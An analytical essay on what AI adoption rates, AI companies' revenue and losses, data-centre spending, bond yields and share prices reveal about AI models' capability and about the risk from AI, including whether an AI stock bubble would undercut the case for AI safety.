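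Firms' reasons for not using AI would be much more informative about the models' capability than the rate of use. Avoiding AI because it makes errors would be evidence of limited capability, whereas a lack of interest would not. The U.S. Census Bureau has begun to ask firms for their reasons, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Somerstep and colleagues found that legal services had the lowest use of any white-collar field, but their data came from WildChat, which offered free access to ChatGPT and made the conversations public, so lawyers with confidential documents had good reason to avoid it.

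### From fast uptake to capability or danger

Appel and colleagues write that AI has spread faster than electricity, personal computers or the internet, and that this reflects how useful it already is. They also give two other reasons for the speed, that AI runs on equipment people already have and that using it takes no training, but neither has much to do with how capable the models are. Connecting a farm to the electricity grid meant putting up poles and wires, while a chatbot takes a minute to open. Other software is a better comparison for judging AI's usefulness by how fast it spreads. Goldschlag points out that the share of American adults on social media rose from 5% to over 40% in five years, and nobody took that as evidence of a powerful technology in the sense that matters for AI risk.

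The growth in daily use is better evidence, though only of capability at the tasks people bring, which are mostly writing, searching and summarising.

Adoption figures should be most useful for judging the danger of job losses, but even there the overall rate is a poor guide. Between May and October 2026, business use rose from about 20% to about 25%. Over the same months, announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI fell from a record 38,579 to 1,265, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. These counts are unreliable, since an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or stop hiring without announcing it. Lichtenberg also reports Goldman Sachs' finding that industries with higher adoption have had weaker job growth. Bonney and colleagues help to reconcile these results. In their data, jobs fell at firms that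 had built AI into their business functions and invested in changing how they operate. Once they accounted for these changes, workers' use of AI for their own tasks was not associated with job losses. The number of firms that reorganise around AI is therefore a better guide to job losses than the number that use it at all.

Surveys and published logs are little help in assessing dangers that come from a few people. The Census Bureau's surveys don't cover criminal gangs. If one conversation in ten million were part of a serious attack, a published sample of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing none. Only the company that holds the full logs could search them for such attacks.

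## Revenue and spending as evidence of capability

Revenue measures something that surveys and usage logs don't, which is how much customers will give up to use AI. A firm may tell a pollster that it uses AI after one free trial, but it is unlikely to keep paying millions of dollars a year for a tool that doesn't help. The best argument from money to capability builds on this. Many people explain AI's small economic effect by saying that new technologies take a long time to spread. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls this explanation "cope" and argues that the models simply can't do enough:

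1. An AI system as capable as a human knowledge worker would be easier for a firm to take on than a new employee.
2. Firms take on new employees all the time, so they would take on such a system quickly.
3. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would pay trillions for a system that could do the same work.
4. AI companies earn nowhere near that much.
5. Their models are therefore nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

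Patel gives several reasons for the first premise. A human-level AI could read all of a firm's messages and files in minutes, and its copies could share what they learned. Hiring a person is risky because good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones, but a firm that has tested one copy of a model knows what the next copy will be like. Patel also borrows a point from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy straight away and a human-level AI could do so in the same way.

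Patel openly states the premise linking revenue to capability, and answers the usual objection that even an excellent model would take years to spread. If Patel is right, low revenue would be very unlikely if human-level AI existed, so it is strong evidence that human-level AI doesn't exist.

### The size of the gap

Patel wrote that laboratory revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", which would make it 10,000 times too small. The gap was closer to three orders of magnitude. *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 2.6 times its revenue a year earlier, which implies about $3.8 billion for the earlier quarter. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion over the same period. The table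 multiplies each quarter's revenue by four and compares the two companies' combined total with three possible yardsticks.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue at an annual rate | $21 billion | $108 billion |
| Wages of $50 trillion, divided by revenue | 2,400 | 460 |
| Wages of $10 trillion, divided by revenue | 480 | 93 |
| AI spending of $2 trillion, divided by revenue | 95 | 19 |

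A gap of four orders of magnitude would have required knowledge workers to earn about $210 trillion, far more than the world produces in a year. The gap was only about two orders of magnitude when measured against the "trillions" that Patel expects firms to pay. Including Google and other developers would shrink it further.

This correction doesn't defeat Patel's argument, because a 95-fold gap still needs an explanation. But the correction matters to anyone who uses the gap to judge how far away human-level AI is. Revenue grew about fivefold in the year after Patel's comparison. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would close in just under three years and a ten-thousandfold gap in nearly six. Anyone who took low revenue in 2025 as evidence of weak models should also take the fivefold rise as evidence that the models have become more useful.

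### Slow reorganisation

The slow electrification of American factories is one reply to Patel. According to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and the change was not complete until the 1940s. Rinehart draws on the economic historian Paul David, who called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". In David's account, factories at first used a large electric motor to turn the same shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, and gained little. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

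The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson devised the productivity J-curve to describe how this kind of delay affects statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year. The firm then asks ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity drops by 10% because the statistics don't count the better way of working that the ten are developing. Later the ten return to their old jobs and the new methods raise output to $12 million, so measured productivity is a third above its low point. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

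However, the J-curve describes productivity, not the revenue that Patel's argument is about. A firm at the bottom of the curve may already be paying heavily for AI. The curve can therefore explain why productivity gains are missing from the statistics, but it explains low AI sales only if firms also delay most of their buying until they have reorganised.

The economist Robin Hanson argues more generally, in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, that general purpose technologies (the "GPTs" of the title) are slow to have a large effect. Steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades because firms had to reorganise and build other things to go with them, and Hanson expects the same of AI. Some economists think AI will be faster because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that getting economic value from AI takes much more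 than that, and that many who have tried report finding it hard.

Unlike a motor, though, a human-level AI could redesign a factory, at least as well as the managers and consultants whom firms now pay to do it. Electrification is therefore a good guide to how fast a tool spreads, but a poor one to the system that Patel imagines. Hanson and Patel may both be partly right. Today's models could fall well short of a human worker, as Patel concludes, and also earn much less than they will once firms have reorganised around them, which Patel denies.

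The comparison with immigrants also has a weakness. Immigrants join organisations designed for people, and they can legally sign contracts, hold medical licences and be held liable for their mistakes. An equally able AI would have none of these advantages. These barriers could delay sales in medicine, law and auditing for years, but they probably couldn't account for the whole gap, because a lot of office work needs no licence.

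### Reliability and missing tools

In January 2026 Patel discussed the economics of AI with Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 American mortgage crisis, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a written exchange published as Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* Clark's explanation of why programmers adopted AI first is another reply to Patel. A programmer can have a model write code, test it and put it to use without leaving the computer. In most other work, people had to carry information back and forth between the model and the rest of their work. This became easier when developers gave models web search and standard ways to connect to other software, and Clark expected other knowledge workers to follow programmers in adopting AI.

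If Clark is right, revenue is low partly because software around the model is missing. Somebody can write that software in months, and the same model then brings in more revenue.

Unreliability is different because it limits capability. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time. A firm might refuse to pay for the first model and pay a lot for the second, although they differ by only four percentage points per step. People who blame unreliability for low revenue therefore agree with Patel that the models fall short, but they have good reason to object to "nowhere near", because revenue can be a hundred times too low when the models are only slightly too weak.

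Patel makes a similar point in his essay. Workers differ enormously in how much value they add, and the best add a disproportionate share. A model that matches the median worker will therefore earn less than people expect, but when models match the best, Patel thinks "their impact might be quite explosive".

### Value that goes to customers

Burry told a story about the investor Warren Buffett, who owned a department store in the 1960s. When the store across the street installed an escalator, Buffett's store had to install one too. Neither store gained an advantage, and only the shoppers were better off. Burry thinks most uses of AI will turn out this way. Patel accepted that if AI proves important and nobody who makes or sells it earns large profits, the value must go to customers.

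Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites research on earlier technologies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. An online shop's profits are a poor measure of either gain.

But Burry's story is about the stores, and the company that made the escalators still got paid twice. The story explains why AI companies earn little only if we add that they compete on price. If AI did work worth $20 trillion in wages and competition pushed its price down to 1% of those wages, the sellers would earn only $200 billion. Patel's third premise would then be false, and human-level AI could exist with revenue not far above today's.

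Prices have fallen, but not by enough to explain the gap so far. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, which is small compared with the $17 billion it earned. A shortage of computing power also limits how far prices can fall. Anthropic says that computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under long contracts. If a system that could replace an office worker went on sale during such a shortage, firms would probably bid its price up rather than get it for almost nothing.

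### What low revenue rules out

Patel's argument is still good evidence that in December 2025 no company was selling a full substitute for knowledge workers at a competitive price. Slow reorganisation and price competition could each explain part of the gap, but revenue from such a product would very likely still have appeared in at least one company's accounts.

The argument, however, is about human-level AI, which Patel defines as AI that could completely automate something like 95% of knowledge-work jobs. A model can be dangerous long before that. Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic withheld from general release, appeared four months after Patel's essay, and its skill at breaking into computers didn't depend on being able to automate other knowledge work. A test based on trillions of dollars in revenue can't detect this kind of capability, or a human-level system that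 a laboratory has built but not yet sold.

Patel also does not offer the argument as reassurance. In the same essay, he predicts human-level AI within a decade or two, which is compatible with low revenue today, and says that people underestimate how much AI will change things.

### A revenue forecast for 2026

In the January exchange, the moderator asked what news would change the participants' minds. Patel would be surprised if AI laboratories earned less than $40 billion or more than $200 billion in 2026, because that would mean AI had slowed down or sped up considerably. Burry named AI agents displacing millions of jobs at the biggest companies, or sales of AI applications reaching $500 billion. Clark named a finding about capability, that making models larger had stopped improving them.

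Most of the year's results are now available to compare with Patel's range. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Anthropic's October share prospectus gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Adding $17 billion for the third quarter brings the nine-month total to $33.3 billion. OpenAI's revenue was about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. Even without OpenAI's first quarter, the two companies' combined revenue was about $50 billion by the end of September, which is already above the lower limit of Patel's range.

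The AI laboratories' combined revenue for the year is very unlikely to reach $200 billion, the top of Patel's range. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If OpenAI brings in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and Anthropic matches its third-quarter revenue, the two companies will finish the year with roughly $85 billion. All the other laboratories would have to add $115 billion to reach the top of the range. Patel's forecast was still a good one, because the geometric midpoint of its $40 billion to $200 billion range is about $89 billion, close to the two companies' projected total.

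Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, so their figures can't simply be added or compared. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some sales through partners. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $30, the sale counts as $100 under the first method and $70 under the second. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

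In the same exchange Patel called revenue from AI applications so far "less informative than raw predictions" about capabilities. This is compatible with Patel's December essay, which inferred from low revenue that models were weak at the time. In January Patel was discussing whether the huge investment in data centres would pay off, which depends on what later models can do.

### Why losses and growth are hard to read

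Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses in business history. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the loss to an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. When investors value the company more highly, those shares are worth more, and the company must record the increase as a loss. Most of the loss therefore came from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. Excluding this and several other charges, Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, according to Tully.

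Anthropic reported at least three different results for the third quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, again mostly from the notes. Its operating loss was $567 million, which it attributes mainly to expensive short-term computing power. Its adjusted operating profit, which excludes share-based pay and a charge for matching employees' charitable donations, was about $2.6 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
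|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| The same margin in the second quarter | 19% | −150% |

OpenAI's loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the two quarters but shrank in proportion to sales. Either "widening losses" or "improving margins" would be an accurate headline. Dina (2026) chose the first in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and quotes The Wall Street Journal's judgement that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

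These accounts help test McNamee's premise that hardly any business customers pay more for AI than it costs to provide. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was earning less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was earning more than two dollars, which makes the premise hard to maintain for Anthropic. It might still be true of OpenAI, but an overall loss doesn't prove it, because a company can make money on every customer and still lose money overall by spending on research.

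Profit is a poor guide to capability. One company keeps 15 cents of each dollar of sales and another loses $1.09, yet their best public models are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Their profits differ because of what they charge, what they pay for computing power and how much they invest in future models.

A single company's growth mostly depends on how its models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to a weak period in the practical quality of its models relative to others, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents. A customer who switches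 between the two raises one company's revenue and lowers the other's whether or not AI as a whole has improved, so the industry's total revenue is better evidence of overall improvement.

### Spending is not productivity

AI companies' revenue depends on customers, while their spending on data centres depends on what they expect to sell later, so the spending is weaker evidence of what their models can do now. People still cite it as proof that AI is transforming the economy. In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in data centres and information processing technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of that year, as Fortune (2025) reported. This does not show that AI was making the country more productive, because the calculation concerned what companies had bought, and those purchases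 would have added as much to investment even if the equipment had never worked.

In November 2026, Furman (2026) asked a better question in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*: how large would the economy have been without the boom? By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces). Using a model of the American economy that Federal Reserve staff have relied on since 1996, Furman estimated that this spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

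Imports explain nearly all of the difference. If an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports, which are subtracted from GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes to imports, or about 1% of GDP, which leaves 0.3%. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows the same pattern in the official figures for the third quarter. Statisticians had underestimated both AI investment and AI-related imports, and the two affected growth by about the same amount.

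The rise in share prices that came with the boom has made households wealthier and more willing to spend. Furman estimates the total effect, including this extra spending, at about 0.6% of GDP. The model predicts that if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after, though Furman warns that this is only one model.

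None of these estimates includes any benefit from using AI. The model's result would be the same if the data centres stood idle, so neither AI's supporters nor its critics can cite 0.3% as its contribution to productivity. Furman discusses productivity separately and thinks AI has begun to raise it slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Other economists at the Federal Reserve agree that the effect is small so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI, though they still expect large and lasting gains from AI eventually. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives, who believed AI had raised their firms' productivity by more than the measured gains. This gap could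 be an early stage of the J-curve, or the executives could be overestimating AI's effect, as the programmers in METR's trial did. If it is the J-curve, measured gains should start to catch up at the firms that reorganised first.

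## Market prices and the argument from a bubble

Revenue comes from what customers buy now, while bond and share prices depend on what investors expect years ahead. Some economists have therefore used these prices to study whether investors expect AI to transform the world or end it. People more often make a cruder argument, that AI isn't dangerous because AI shares are in a bubble, meaning their prices have risen well above what later earnings will justify.

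### Interest rates before a boom or a catastrophe

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look at the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation. They consider two kinds of transformative AI, one that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year and one that kills everybody. People who expected either within a few years would have less reason to save, because they would expect to be much richer by then or dead. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so the real interest rate rises.

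A standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule, expresses this:

r = ρ + h + γg

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ is time preference, or how much people prefer having things sooner. The yearly extinction hazard, h, is roughly the probability that humanity dies out in a given year. The growth rate of consumption is g, and γ is risk aversion, which in this formula measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. (Chow and colleagues count h as part of ρ, but it is clearer to write it separately.)

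In the following example, ρ is 1% and γ is 1.

| What people expect | Time preference | Extinction hazard | Risk aversion × growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| A boom | 1% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| A likely catastrophe | 1% | 8% | 2% | 11% |

Both the boom and the catastrophe raise the rate to 11%, so we can't infer from the rate alone which one people expect. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%.

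Actual rates were far lower. At the end of 2022 the American government could borrow for 30 years at a real rate of 1.6%, and no real rate in the researchers' data had exceeded 5%. In *AGI and the EMH*, the online post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues put published AI forecasts into a fuller version of the formula. Without transformative AI, the model predicted a 30-year rate of 2.8%. Cotra's forecast, which implied a 45% chance by 2043, raised the prediction to 5.9%. A 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, and that anyone who disagreed could make a lot of money by betting on higher rates.

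However, the model predicts nearly the same interest rate for safe and dangerous AI. When Chow and colleagues raised the probability that transformative AI would kill everyone from 0% to 100%, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. So even if investors were perfectly informed, we could infer from a high rate that they expected transformative AI, but not whether they expected to survive it.

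A low rate would be more informative, since it counts against both outcomes, but many other things affect interest rates. In the paper's data, which cover up to 89 countries, real rates rose by about half a point for each percentage point rise in expected growth. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes. Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% would outweigh every other influence. That is plausible if investors confidently expect such growth, but the effect of a small chance of it could easily go unnoticed. In their model, a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add only half a point to rates.

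### Bond yields when new models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies how interest rates changed when new models appeared, rather than the level of rates. The July 2026 version measures the yields on American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at the current price, so the yield falls when the price rises.

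Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi had found the same pattern in an earlier version that covered only 2023 and 2024. To check whether it could be a coincidence, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With 15 trading days on either side of a release and an adjustment for testing many bonds, a result this extreme came up about 4% of the time. With 30 trading days on either side, the figure was about 13%. This is moderate evidence of a real effect. More than half of the releases were in 2025, so many of the periods overlap, which makes it harder to separate the effect of one release from that of the next.

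Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the releases where the forecast moved closer. This makes a coincidence less likely, but it is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts, which is that yields should rise when people expect transformative AI sooner.

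Taken literally, the formula implies that, with a risk aversion of 2, the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or so much abundance that money no longer matters. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by risk aversion. It would be odd for investors to see an impressive new model and conclude that growth will be slower or extreme outcomes less likely.

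The formula treats everybody as one average person, but the gains from AI may go mostly to people who own shares, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds expect to be worse off. In a model of this kind built by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). Rates could also fall if the people who gain from AI are already rich and save most of what they gain.

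Another explanation is that faster growth would bring in more tax and make American government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield on it. Kung, Paron and a co-author also doubt, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that falling yields have to mean investors expect less growth. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

Who controls the model may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download, and fell around releases of closed models, which their developers keep to themselves. This fits an explanation based on who receives the gains, but doesn't prove it.

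Bond investors therefore seem to care about new AI models, which is some evidence that they take large effects seriously. But nobody can yet say what a fall in yields implies about their beliefs, so citing a fall as a sign that they think AI has become safer would be a mistake.

### Betting on the end of the world

Chow and colleagues think investors would act on good evidence that transformative AI was near, because they could profit from it. If real rates were three percentage points too low, a bet on American government bonds alone could be worth about $1 trillion. *no the emh does not imply that markets have long agi*, a reply posted on the same forum, argues that the profit would come too late. (The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect all public information.) An investor gains nothing from a bet that pays out when everyone is dead or too rich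 to care about money. The bet is worthwhile only if other people change their minds early enough for the investor to spend the winnings.

Such an investor could still borrow and spend. Chow and colleagues give the example of somebody who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year. If this person borrows $10 at no interest, they expect to repay only $5 on average, so borrowing is attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%. The reply argues that no individual can spend enough to affect interest rates in a world with at least $500 trillion in assets. Roughly tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved. Interest rates would then reflect the views of well-off households more than those of the best-informed investors.

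This objection is strong for a catastrophe that comes with little warning, but weaker if people expect years of visible change first. A commenter on the reply also points out that many investors who expect transformative AI soon bet on it by buying AI shares, because the returns are better than on bonds and because they think property may still matter afterwards. Their purchases are some evidence about the futures in which shareholders survive.

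### What a share price leaves out

Suppose a share in an AI company will be worth $300 if the company succeeds and $50 if it doesn't, while a bond will pay $100 in either case. If everyone dies, both are worth nothing, because nobody is left to collect the money. The table shows the average payoff of each, ignoring interest.

| | No chance of extinction | 20% chance of extinction, same prospects if people survive | 20% chance of extinction, better prospects if people survive |
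|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the company succeeds | 40% | 32% | 48% |
| Probability that it doesn't | 60% | 48% | 32% |
| Value of the share | $150 | $120 | $160 |
| Value of the bond | $100 | $80 | $80 |
| Value of the share in bonds | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the second column of figures, the danger reduces the value of the share and the bond by the same proportion, so it gives investors no reason to sell one and buy the other. Andrews and Farboodi show more generally that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on the futures in which the payment is worth having. The danger can lower both prices only if people respond by spending their money instead of saving it.

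The last column is more realistic if the same advances make AI both more profitable and more dangerous. The share is then worth $160, more than it was worth without any danger. A high valuation is therefore compatible with either a high or a low risk of extinction.

Share prices are hard to interpret even when AI is safe. In an appendix to their post, Chow and colleagues point out that a government might take over a company that developed transformative AI, or that a company with no publicly traded shares might develop it first. The second problem is smaller now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Faster growth could also lower share prices by raising interest rates. A share that earns $5 a year forever is worth $100 at an interest rate of 5%. If its earnings double to $10 but the rate rises to 11%, it is worth only about $91.

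A commenter defends using chip makers' share prices as a guide, arguing that a higher interest rate affects all shares, so what matters is how chip makers do compared with other companies. This is a reasonable way to measure how much demand investors expect for AI. It doesn't show whether they expect extinction, which would wipe out the shareholders of every company.

Disasters that leave survivors are different, because they hurt some companies more than others. Chow and colleagues cite a study which found that during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, share prices fell further for companies whose headquarters were more exposed to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Share prices could similarly contain information about the risk of an AI-assisted attack on banks, if investors were thinking about it.

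Many investors don't seem to think about extinction. In September 2026, after Anthropic insiders warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, Peck asked analysts and investors whether this concerned them (*AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, 2026). "No," said Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, who explained that the question doesn't usually come up in meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial company Siebert, was far more worried about operational or security failures, such as the faulty update that wiped out a good part of the software company CrowdStrike's market value. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the danger could even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves.

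None of them told Peck that the danger was small. They left it out of their decisions, and as Peck observes, existential risk is hard to hedge, meaning that no investment protects against it. Investors would have the same reason to ignore a 20% risk as a one-in-a-million risk, so their calm is very weak evidence of its size. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' original post had objected to the interest-rate argument on similar grounds. Prices combine what traders think, so if hardly any traders have considered the probability of transformative AI, prices can't reveal it.

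### From a bubble to an invented danger

The argument from a bubble has three steps:

1. AI shares are far too expensive, or have already crashed. (Financial.)
2. AI is therefore much weaker than people believed. (Capability.)
3. The danger was therefore invented, or at least greatly exaggerated. (Risk.)

People rarely write out all three, but several writers on AI safety have tried to answer the argument before a crash makes it popular. Kelsey Piper did so in her Vox newsletter *How AI's booms and busts are a distraction* in August 2024, when people were complaining about delayed models and a lack of popular AI products. Piper predicted that if superintelligence didn't arrive within a few years, many people would conclude that "we didn't need AI safety".

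The second step is weak because share prices can crash for many reasons. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 60% of its value in 2022, the same year ChatGPT came out. In *AI stocks could crash* (2024), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, uses Nvidia's fall to argue that another crash was quite possible. Investors expected very rapid growth, so Todd thought prices could tumble if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year. Revenue could fall short of that while the models kept improving.

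Leicht adds that nobody can invest in "AI being a big deal", only in particular companies that may or may not benefit. The developers of the models will do well if customers buy AI directly from them, but the companies that build products on top of the models may do better if the models become interchangeable. Investors have put money into both, so some will lose it whichever way AI develops. Prices also respond erratically to technical news. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, this advance in AI made AI shares fall. Leicht thinks the stock market overreacted then, and underreacted when OpenAI announced its first reasoning models.

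A crash would still be some evidence that the models are weak, since disappointing models are one possible cause. Suppose the probability of a crash in the next two years is 30% if AI is going to transform the economy within a decade, and 45% if it isn't. A crash would then lower a 50% probability of transformation to 40%. These numbers are made up, but a crash would be much stronger evidence only if crashes were rare when a technology succeeds, and the history of railways and the internet suggests they aren't. Testing the models is a more direct way to find out whether they have stopped improving.

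Piper's reply mainly concerns the third step. In Piper's account, the case for AI safety is that AI that reasons as well as people do, but much faster, seems possible, would be extremely valuable, and would be dangerous to release without a way to supervise it. None of this depends on whether today's companies make money. If a company promises a powerful and dangerous system and fails to build it, Piper thinks we should be glad of the extra time.

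The worry also predates the boom. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher who responded gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. The researchers could have been wrong, but the share prices of 2026 could not have influenced their answers.

Piper conceded that the next generation of language models probably wouldn't be powerful enough to be dangerous. A crash caused by weak models would support that kind of claim and make it reasonable to worry less about the near future. It would be much weaker evidence about what somebody might build in fifteen years with different methods.

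### Scherer's argument

In an essay for the LPE Project that contrasts a bubble with an apocalypse, Matthew Scherer mostly argues from weak AI to a bubble, the reverse of the argument from a bubble. Scherer argues that language models predict plausible text without regard to whether it is true, so their errors are permanent, and that AI agents repeat and amplify these errors. In Scherer's view, this is why AI has brought no measurable productivity gains across the economy and why most companies see no return on it. Scherer considers fears of mass job losses and extinction speculative, and argues that investors have bet enormous sums on a transformation that isn't happening.

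Scherer's warning about the economy doesn't depend on all of this. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily involved in AI, make up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500. Scherer expects the big technology companies to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. More and more of this money is borrowed, and many of the loans fall due within a few years. Scherer therefore thinks a crash is likely even if AI transforms the economy, but more slowly than investors expect. This is a sound reason to worry about a bubble, and someone who expects superintelligence could accept it.

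The part about capability is much weaker. A system that predicts text can still be accurate at tasks where it can check its work, for example by running a program to test it. Claude Mythos Preview is also a language model, and it is skilled at hacking. Scherer also cites METR's trial with programmers, but it tested tools from early 2025. Even if today's models were as unreliable as Scherer believes, later ones might not be.

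Scherer also has a political reason for challenging the technology companies. If politicians accept that an AI revolution is imminent, they will debate only how to respond, which suits the industry. Scherer's best example is a report by Senator Bernie Sanders, which warned that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs. The key source for that figure was ChatGPT, which the senator's staff had asked to estimate which jobs were most vulnerable. It is fair to object to such evidence, but the same objection applies to inferring from a share price that AI will not replace so many jobs.

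### How much a crash would slow AI down

The argument from a bubble is partly right. Investors' money pays for the computing power behind future models, so a crash could make those models weaker than they would otherwise have been. Todd and Leicht both expect this effect to be limited.

| | Todd | Leicht |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on progress | A 50% fall in AI share prices might delay transformative AI by a couple of years | Developers would have somewhat less computing power and talent, but progress would continue |
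| Why it would be limited | Past investment has already "baked in" much of the growth in computing power | Funding for the next few years of construction is mostly committed |
| What could make it worse | Companies now borrow more of the money they spend on computing | Governments could lose interest and withdraw their support |

The two estimates are closer than they seem. Leicht writes that bursting the bubble can't stop progress towards advanced AI, and a two-year delay wouldn't stop it. But Leicht goes further than Todd in suggesting that all the computing power needed for AGI may already be on the way. That claim is less certain, because nobody knows how much computing power AGI would need.

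An example with made-up numbers shows why the effect might come late. Suppose the computing power available to developers doubles every year, and a crash slows this to a doubling every two years. The slowdown starts only after two years, because the equipment for those years is already on order, so computing power still reaches four times today's level by then. It then reaches eight times today's level after four years instead of three, and sixteen times after six years instead of four. The delay keeps growing for as long as investment stays low.

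The main uncertainty is whether investment would stay low. Todd originally thought share prices could crash without much effect on spending, because the big technology companies could pay for data centres with steady profits from their other businesses. Todd later acknowledged that this became less plausible as borrowing increased. More borrowing also weakens Leicht's point about commitments, since a company that can't renew its loans may have to cancel orders it has already announced. Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, reports growing fear that debt will burst the bubble, but doesn't expect money to be what derails AI.

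The chips in a bankrupt company's data centre would still work, and a new owner who bought them cheaply could rent them out for less. A crash would therefore disrupt plans for the largest future models more than the use of existing ones. It might postpone dangerous systems nobody has built yet, but it would do little about the misuse of current models.

### What a crash would do to AI policy

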